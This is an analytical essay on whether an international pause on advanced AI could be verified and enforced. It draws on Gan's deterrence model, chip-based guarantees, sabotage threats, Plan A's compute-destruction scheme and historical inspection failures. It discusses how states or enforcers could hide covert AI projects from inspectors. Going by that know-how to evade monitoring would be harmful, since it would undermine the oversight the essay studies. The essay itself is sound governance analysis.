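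| Follower six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 | Never begins |
| Equal rivals, six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never begins |
| Equal rivals, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with this stronger follower possible, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

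If the rivals are exactly equal, one that cheats is ahead from its first day of secret work. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. An agreement between equals therefore depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive.

Unequal prospects can also undermine an agreement. If the leader expects 60% of the control in an open race, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to break it. Cooperation then ends at month 2.9. Plan A would narrow the gap between the United States and China in computing power and research. In Gan's model, that would leave both with less time to respond to a violation.

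### What the dates depend on

The month 18.9 figure depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast of how long a real pause could last. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks of catastrophe instead of the milder ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, cooperation ends at month 0.1 because the agreement prevents too little harm to justify the monitoring.

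The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the main example, the leader is still the first to reach AI better than any human expert, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower's early lead is decisive only if the follower can use it before then.

The model also omits false alarms, which could be a serious problem. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is cheating, and inspectors would raise an alarm 32% of the time if the rival were cheating and 5% of the time if it were complying. Only about 12% of alarms would then be genuine. A government that restarted its programme after every alarm would usually be starting a race against a rival that had complied.

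### A cheat that keeps its head start

Gan assumes that if cheating is discovered in time, the two sides return to an ordinary race. But a side that has cheated secretly for months may keep some of its lead.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, put numbers on this advantage. The guarantees would come from a secure processor on each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had computed or make it refuse forbidden work. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first side to defect would otherwise win, complying pays if

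U(1 − q)p < 1.

With U = 1.5 and q = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 0.74. The first defector would need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating made sense.

With the same numbers, a head start makes the inspectors' job harder. Suppose that a cheat always wins the race if nobody discovers it in time. If discovery leads to an even race, then T = 1.35 and P = 0.675, and inspectors need a 52% chance of timely detection to remove the incentive to cheat. If the cheat still has a 60% chance of winning after discovery, they need a 65% chance of timely detection. If it has a 74% chance of winning, even certain detection only just removes the incentive.

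Aarne and Petrie point out that the result is sensitive to U. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, p must be below 0.56, and inspectors need an 89% chance of detecting cheating even if discovery leads to an even race. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes racing look worse than it would to a state that would rather be conquered by other humans than see humanity go extinct.

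Aarne and Petrie think that agreements would probably be more stable if they relied on chips that only report what they are doing, rather than chips that refuse forbidden work. If one state secretly found a way around the restrictions on chips that refuse, its rivals' chips would still be locked, and it could extend its lead while they worked out how to unlock them. Chips that only report leave every side free to respond, which keeps p close to one half.

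They make an exception for the case where a burst of forbidden work lasting only hours could be decisive. No response would then be fast enough, and chips that blocked the work would be better. They did not find this case plausible in April 2025. Whether it stays implausible depends on how much computing power builds up during a ban.

### When a breakout ends the game

Unlike cheating in a cartel, a successful AI breakout might leave nobody able to punish the cheat. Suppose the cheat then gets T in every later period, complying would have given it R, and the discount factor is δ. Cheating is worth T/(1 − δ) and complying is worth R/(1 − δ), so cheating is the better choice whenever T exceeds R, however patient the party is. Critics of a pause conclude that the usual theory of repeated cooperation does not support one.

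They are right that a threat to punish the cheat after its breakout is empty. But the other parties can still act before it. If inspectors discover the project in time with probability π, and the cheat then gets P in every later period, the average value of cheating is

[πP + (1 − π)T]/(1 − δ).

The factor 1/(1 − δ) cancels from both sides of the comparison, leaving the original threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). Patience no longer helps, so the agreement depends entirely on detection and its consequences.

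Cheating near the known end of a pause achieves nothing, because a breakout takes time. In Gan's 36-month example, a project that started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. This differs from the standard theory of cooperation with a fixed last round, which predicts that cooperation will unravel because everyone cheats in that round, then in the round before it, and so on.

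The critics' stronger argument is that forbidden AI research can look much like permitted research until it succeeds, so inspectors may never be certain that a rival is complying. A cautious government might then decide that its worst regret would be to have complied alone. But deterrence does not require certainty, and a government trying to minimise its worst regret would also have to consider how much it would regret losing control of its own secret project.

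AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site, questioned staff and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for large runs at known data centres, but less so for smaller experiments that resemble safety research or for sites that inspectors do not know about.

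A small annual risk adds up over a long ban. If someone has a 2% chance of breaking out successfully each year, the cumulative chance reaches 18% after ten years and 45% after 30. Such odds are easier to accept in a ban meant to buy time for safety research than in one meant to be permanent.

### Threatening sabotage

Compliers could respond to a violation by stopping the project instead of racing against it. Under a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner dominance or escape control. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre.

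*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence of this kind needs a clear limit that rivals can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, and a credible willingness to do so. It leaves open whether governments could develop the means of sabotage quickly enough, whether they could sabotage the same project repeatedly, and whether leaders would decide to act. Sabotage will be easier if dangerous AI requires large training runs.

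The big advantage of sabotage over a restart is that the compliers do not have to build dangerous AI themselves. The threat can therefore be credible when Gan's leader would rather wait than race. But the saboteur has to know where the covert project is, whereas a government could restart its own programme on good evidence that such a project existed somewhere.

Sabotage that only stops the project may also be a weak deterrent. If X is a cheat's payoff after discovery, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − X). The table uses Gan's values for T and R.

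| Response to discovery | X | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage destroys the project, and the ban continues | 2.4 | 88% |
| Everyone races | 1.0 | 32% |
| Sabotage and heavy sanctions | 0 | 22% |

In the first row, the cheater loses only the 0.1 it invested, regains the benefits of the ban, and could try again later. Compliers who want to deter cheating without threatening a race therefore need a further penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of other computing power.

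### Computing power that rivals can destroy

Plan A includes such a penalty. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the new data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes it as "a version of MAIM".

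*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains the unusual locations. A country could not defend data centres so close to its rival, so it would probably destroy them itself as it left, and neither side would need to bomb them. Data centres at home would be harder to attack, which would make war over them more likely and their destruction less certain.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in his 80,000 Hours interview that the deal gets stronger every year. As the two economies come to depend on the new data centres, going back to the computing power of 2029 would hurt both more.

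But the growing losses also make the threat harder to carry out. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research group sympathetic to the plan, describes a scenario in which the United States cheats and China has to choose a response. Both countries would lose their data centres if China enforced the deal, but keep them if it raced instead. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The logic of nuclear deterrence, in which the certainty of retaliation stops each side from attacking, could here stop each side from enforcing the agreement.

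Kokotajlo's point is persuasive for a government deciding whether to abandon the deal openly, because that government would expect to lose its own data centres. A covert cheat would care more about whether its rival would really act, and Forethought has the better argument on that question.

Growth in computing power could also leave less time to catch a cheater. In Plan A, the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosive burst of AI progress about five times faster. Forethought calculates that a burst that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors would have to detect the burst and governments would have to respond within that time. Aarne and Petrie thought that agreements based on reporting would become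 unstable in this case.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres as soon as they detect a violation. This would make the threat fast and credible, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. It also suggests stopping chip production and letting AI improve slowly through better software. That would give rivals more time to respond, although covert projects can obtain new algorithms more easily than chips.

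### How much to keep in reserve

Each of these responses depends on how much computing power the parties keep ready. A reserve lets compliant parties restart quickly, which makes a secret project less likely to win, but it also gives a cheat more chips to misuse.

Suppose a covert project needs 18 years. Compliers that could restart and catch up in one year would have 17 years to discover it. Compliers that had dismantled their chips and needed ten years to rebuild would have eight. If a breakthrough then cut the project's time to nine years, the first group would still have eight years to discover it, but the second could not rebuild in time even if it discovered the project on its first day, and would have to rely on sabotage or force.

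If the reserve is large, the danger is that a state will use its own idle chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that when chips only report their work, the parties still own a lot of unrestricted computing power, so the end of an agreement could set off an extremely fast race. A larger reserve gives compliers more protection against a hidden project but makes a sudden collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

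A reserve in sealed storage might be a reasonable compromise if all sides monitor the seals. Opening it would alert everyone, so the reserve would help compliant states respond to a violation much more than it would help a covert cheat. The seals would not stop a state willing to break the agreement openly.

Plan A would let both countries keep such "cold storage" if the new data centres were destroyed. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the stocks would be small enough to be less dangerous and would reflect the balance of power before the deal, so the United States would not end up worse off for having signed. But this also weakens China's incentive to enforce the agreement. Forethought notes that in 2040 China would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. If the United States cheated, China would weaken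 its own position by carrying out its threat to destroy the data centres. Larger Chinese reserves would make the threat more believable but give the United States less reason to accept the deal.

The co-author estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal in its first ten years, or comes close enough to force governments to respond, and about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens in the same period. If those estimates are roughly right, the size of the reserve should depend more on how dangerous an open collapse would be than on how quickly compliers could respond to a secret project.

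## Is whoever runs verification best placed to cheat?

The detection thresholds in the previous section depend on inspectors reporting what they find. In Gan's model, every finding is truthful and public, but a cheating enforcer could suppress findings about its own project. An enforcer that nobody else can inspect is therefore probably the party best placed to cheat. If two rivals enforce a ban together and watch each other, they have little advantage over each other but a large one over everyone else.

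With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0), a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter an ordinary party. Suppose the enforcer's own chance of discovery is only 5%. Cheating is then worth

0.95 × 3.2 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 3.09,

which is well above the 2.5 it would get by complying. More inspections of everyone else would not change this result.

### How enforcing a ban could help a cheat

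An enforcer knows what the inspectors watch and how closely. It also helps decide which findings count as violations, so evidence against it may never leave its own files. Both advantages make it less likely to be caught cheating.

An enforcer may also be able to work faster. It needs experts and computing power that the ban denies to others, so that it can recognise forbidden research and test suspicious models. In Gan's main example, a covert project takes 12 months. If the enforcer's lawful chips and staff cut that to six, the chance of discovery would fall from 32% to about 17%, even with honest inspectors, and cheating would be worth about 2.8.

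Inspectors also learn other parties' secrets, such as their training methods and the location of their chips. A cheating inspector could copy the methods and would know how quickly each rival could restart. An enforcer has the authority to stop violations, so it could use a false accusation to shut down the rival best able to catch up. If this power raised T from 3.2 to 4, deterring the enforcer would require a 50% chance of discovery instead of 32%.

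A powerful state that ran the inspections could have all these advantages. An international agency would have fewer, because it has no territory of its own and would find it hard to build anything large without a host government's help.

### The atomic plans of 1946

American officials faced this problem when they designed a plan for international control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a board of consultants wrote for a State Department committee in early 1946, proposed an Atomic Development Authority linked to the United Nations. The Authority would own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and leave the safer parts to individual countries.

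An authority like this would hold the material for atomic bombs, and the consultants worried that a country might seize the plants on its soil. The Authority could not defend them against the host's army, and any UN guard would be "little more than a token". The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have similar ones on theirs.

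A seizure would also be an obvious warning. The consultants thought the thief would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, put the warning time at three months to a year.

The same reasoning suggests dividing an AI inspectorate's own chips among several countries. The 1946 plan was meant to ensure that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would be equally well equipped. Plan A also puts data centres on foreign soil, but its purpose is to let each side destroy the other's. Neither arrangement would stop a host country from secretly misusing a facility without seizing it.

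The plan dealt less well with the country that already had the bomb. The consultants recognised that, because the United States had all the working plants, other countries could either rely on America's peaceful intentions for their security or try to protect themselves by developing "secret atomic enterprises of their own". An enforcer's head start can therefore give others a reason to cheat, even if the enforcer is honest.

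American plants would stay where they were while the Authority was being set up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that if the plan broke down in the meantime, the United States would be "in a favorable position". *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, explains why some officials insisted on this. The United States had sent most of its troops home after the war and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

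The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up international control. The United States promised to give up its bombs once safeguards were working, but never said when. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, also objected that international ownership would lead to "arbitrary action by the control organ". Baruch made this worry harder to answer by insisting that no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an American government history, the Soviets thought fair negotiations were impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries.

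These objections were also convenient for Stalin. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that in August 1945 he started a crash programme to build a bomb, and that Gromyko was later certain Stalin would not have given it up. The majority of the United Nations commission complained that Soviet proposals virtually ignored the search for secret plants. A fairer plan might have failed too. But the Soviets were right about the American head start, which the American plan would have left in place for years.

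The commission later tried to limit the control agency's power. Wu describes a 1947 report under which the agency would hold nuclear material as a trustee for all member states. The treaty would set the rules for where plants went, because the commission thought their location mattered too much to world security to leave to the agency. Inspectors would need a warrant or special consent for some searches. The Soviet Union still rejected the basic principles of ownership and inspection, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

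### American spies among the inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes from 1991, gave the United States a chance to spy on Iraq because the commission relied on experts and equipment lent by governments. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a March 1999 *Washington Post* report summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

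The *Post* reported that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and that the messages had nothing to do with its search for forbidden weapons. Two heads of the commission and the UN Secretary-General denied knowing about the operation. The American government had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman saying that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons.

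That defence is plausible for the security services' messages, since those services helped to hide weapons, but less convincing for ordinary military communications. Some of America's partners also had doubts. According to Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, Britain withdrew its staff after the United States refused to explain how it would use the data.

The restrictions applied only to Iraq, so the United States was not secretly breaking a ban. But the case shows that a powerful state can use inspectors' access for its own purposes without their knowledge. The Arms Control Association thought the reports of spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring of Iraq, but wanted UN employees to do the work wherever possible. A new commission with its own staff replaced UNSCOM that December.

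### A laboratory that cheated and a monitor that did not

Grigory Rodchenkov helped to run the doping in Russian sport that he was in charge of detecting. He headed Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, which the World Anti-Doping Agency had accredited, and he also ran the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. In May 2016, he told the *New York Times* that he had supplied athletes with steroids and that, during the Games, his staff and the Russian security service had worked at night to replace the athletes' urine samples with clean ones.

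Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for the agency, confirmed the main claims that year. He found tampering marks on sample bottles and salt levels that no human body could produce. More than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in or benefited from a wider scheme to hide positive tests. McLaren's findings were stronger evidence about the system than about individuals. In 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned penalties against 28 athletes because it thought the evidence against each of them was too weak.

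Rodchenkov had several of the advantages that an enforcer of an AI ban might have. His laboratory had helped develop better tests for steroids, so he knew what they could detect. He also had custody of the samples and controlled what the laboratory reported. Like the Soviet whaling inspectors, he answered to the state whose cheating he was supposed to catch.

AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, monitored cartels without joining in the cheating. Its clients included firms that had agreed to divide the market for organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics. It collected their sales figures, worked out who had strayed from the agreed shares, and kept sensitive documents in its safe. The European Commission fined it €1,000 in 2003 for helping these firms collude and €348,000 in 2009 for helping two other cartels, but did not accuse it of cheating its clients.

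AC-Treuhand made no peroxides, so it had no quota to exceed, and it would have lost its fees if its clients had stopped trusting it. A company that monitored an AI ban would also want to keep its fees. But superintelligence would be useful to almost anyone who controlled it, so a monitor with no reason to want it would be much harder to find.

### Guarding the guardians

Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of the economic study of rule design, questioned the field's common assumption that somebody will enforce the rules. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, he treated enforcers as players who can also break the rules, for instance by taking bribes. A second group of guards could watch the first, but then a third would have to watch the second, and so on.

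Hurwicz thought the chain could end if some guards preferred to enforce the rules even when they could gain by breaking them. They would not have to be the inspectors at the bottom, as long as they could correct everyone below them. For an AI ban, they might be judges, or intelligence officers who would refuse to hide their own government's violation.

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman studied a different weakness. If everyone complies because a monitor is watching, the monitor never finds anything and can save effort by reporting that all is well without looking. Widespread compliance can therefore weaken inspection. Rahman's solution is to have someone secretly break the rules from time to time and to reward the monitor for noticing.

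For example, suppose a proper check takes effort worth 1 to the inspector, and one visit in 20 is a secret test with a planted violation. The inspector earns 30 for reporting a planted violation and loses 2 for a false alarm. If there are no real violations, an inspector who checks properly gains 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.5 per visit on average. One who never looks and reports no problems gains nothing. One who raises an alarm every time without looking loses 0.4.

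An agency could use such tests to keep its inspectors alert at other people's data centres. But Rahman's scheme needs somebody above the inspectors to plant the violations and pay the rewards. A state at the top of the system has no one above it to do this, and it could easily tell its own secret project from a test.

### Why an enforcer might comply

An enforcer may face a much higher risk of exposure than 5%. Rival intelligence agencies are likely to watch the most powerful party more closely than anyone else. The enforcer also employs people who know what a violation looks like and may object to one. Suppose 100 of them know about a secret project, and each has a 0.4% chance of exposing it in time. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 33%, which is just enough to deter a party with Gan's payoffs.

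The enforcer may also want to keep its position. If holding that position raised the value of complying from 2.5 to 3.1, the enforcer would comply even if its chance of being caught cheating were only 5%. The states that work hardest to establish a ban probably fear AI most, so they may have less desire to win. But if the ban lasts for decades, a government with different views could come to power and inherit control of the inspectors.

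Insiders helped expose the violations in Russia and Iraq, but it took years. Rodchenkov told his story 27 months after the Sochi Games, when he had already left Russia. The *Post* published its report about three years after the Americans installed their equipment. Both delays are much longer than the 12 months that a covert project takes in Gan's main example. They would matter less for a small hidden project that needed 18 years, but an enforcer with lawful chips and experts might finish much sooner.

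The usual remedy is shared inspection, in which rivals inspect together and each keeps its own copy of the evidence. If two independent inspectors each have a 20% chance of discovering a project in time, together they have a 36% chance, and a cheater that corrupts one could still be caught by the other. Sharing adds to the security risk of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it fails if the inspecting states agree to cheat together.

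### Who would judge the enforcers of an AI ban

The MIRI draft relies heavily on shared inspection. The United States and China, as the first members of its Executive Council, would appoint the head of the technical body that does the daily work. The table shows the powers Scher and colleagues would give the two countries and the limits they would place on each power.

| Advantage | What the draft provides | Main limits |
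|---|---|---|
| Knowing what inspectors see | The technical body gives both countries all its information, unfiltered | Each country sees the data on the other |
| Judging evidence | Surprise inspections of suspected sites need both countries' agreement | Each also runs its own verification effort |
| Lawful exceptions | The technical body may allow training above the limit for work it considers safe | Either country can veto an exception |
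| Seeing others' secrets | Staff can examine the code, data and finished models from monitored training runs | The body logs access, and inspectors cannot take data away |
| Stopping others | Any party may use sabotage or force against a suspected violator | Force is a last resort, and the council reviews each case |

Baruch's rule allowed no veto, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept the judgement of a majority it distrusted. On the council, by contrast, either member can veto an inspection of its own sites. If half of all discoveries depended on such inspections, blocking them would cut the chance of finding a 12-month project from 32% to 17%. But a refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its spies and satellites. It could also act on credible evidence without the council's approval.

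Other countries would have less protection. They could ask for an inspection, but the two council members would decide whether it went ahead. If both members wanted a joint project that exceeded the training limit, no other country could veto it. A country that suspected them would also find it hard to leave the agreement and restart its own work. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI says that a state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. If it then raced for superintelligence, the others could act against it. In Gan's model the threat of a race deters cheating, but that threat would therefore hardly restrain the United States and China if they cheated together.

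More council members would make collusion harder, and the draft allows for them. But each new member would also have a veto, and Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree before the rules can change. Sending other countries the same unfiltered data could protect them without adding vetoes, but it would spread military and commercial secrets more widely.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the system by turning centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers into tools for authoritarian rule. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that without an agreement, superintelligence would probably leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That comparison is a good reason to prefer a ban to a race, but it doesn't show that the enforcers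 would obey the ban.

The draft's whistleblower protections deal more directly with cheating by an enforcer. They would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, set up anonymous reporting channels, and have member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rodchenkov's case suggests asylum may matter most, since he spoke publicly only from abroad. An official who exposed a joint American and Chinese project would need a third country willing to defy both.

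*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) leaves the choice of verifier more open, allowing either a government body or a third party. A government would have more ways to respond to a violation, but it would also have more use for the secrets it learned.

Plan A has no central regulator, so neither the United States nor China could clear itself of cheating by controlling one. But officials would still have to interpret the evidence. If a count of the world's AI chips came out 0.25% short, the cause could be a covert project or an accounting error. Officials would have a reason to accept the innocent explanation if they wanted the deal to survive, and to reject it if they wanted to leave. Some of the AI Futures Project's failure scenarios include similar weaknesses, with regulators deferring too much to the companies they oversee or leaders underestimating risks because they want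 their own projects to succeed.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a system like this would always require some trust. Both sides would have to accept the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring devices, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting has not started or is behind schedule.

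Friedman is right that some trust would remain, but two rivals that build their own devices and keep their own records need less of it than countries that depend on a single enforcer. Problems arise when their records disagree. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and a third party to settle disputes. A neutral panel could rule on a disputed chip count fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with an accusation based on secret intelligence, because the accuser might rather lose the case than reveal its source.
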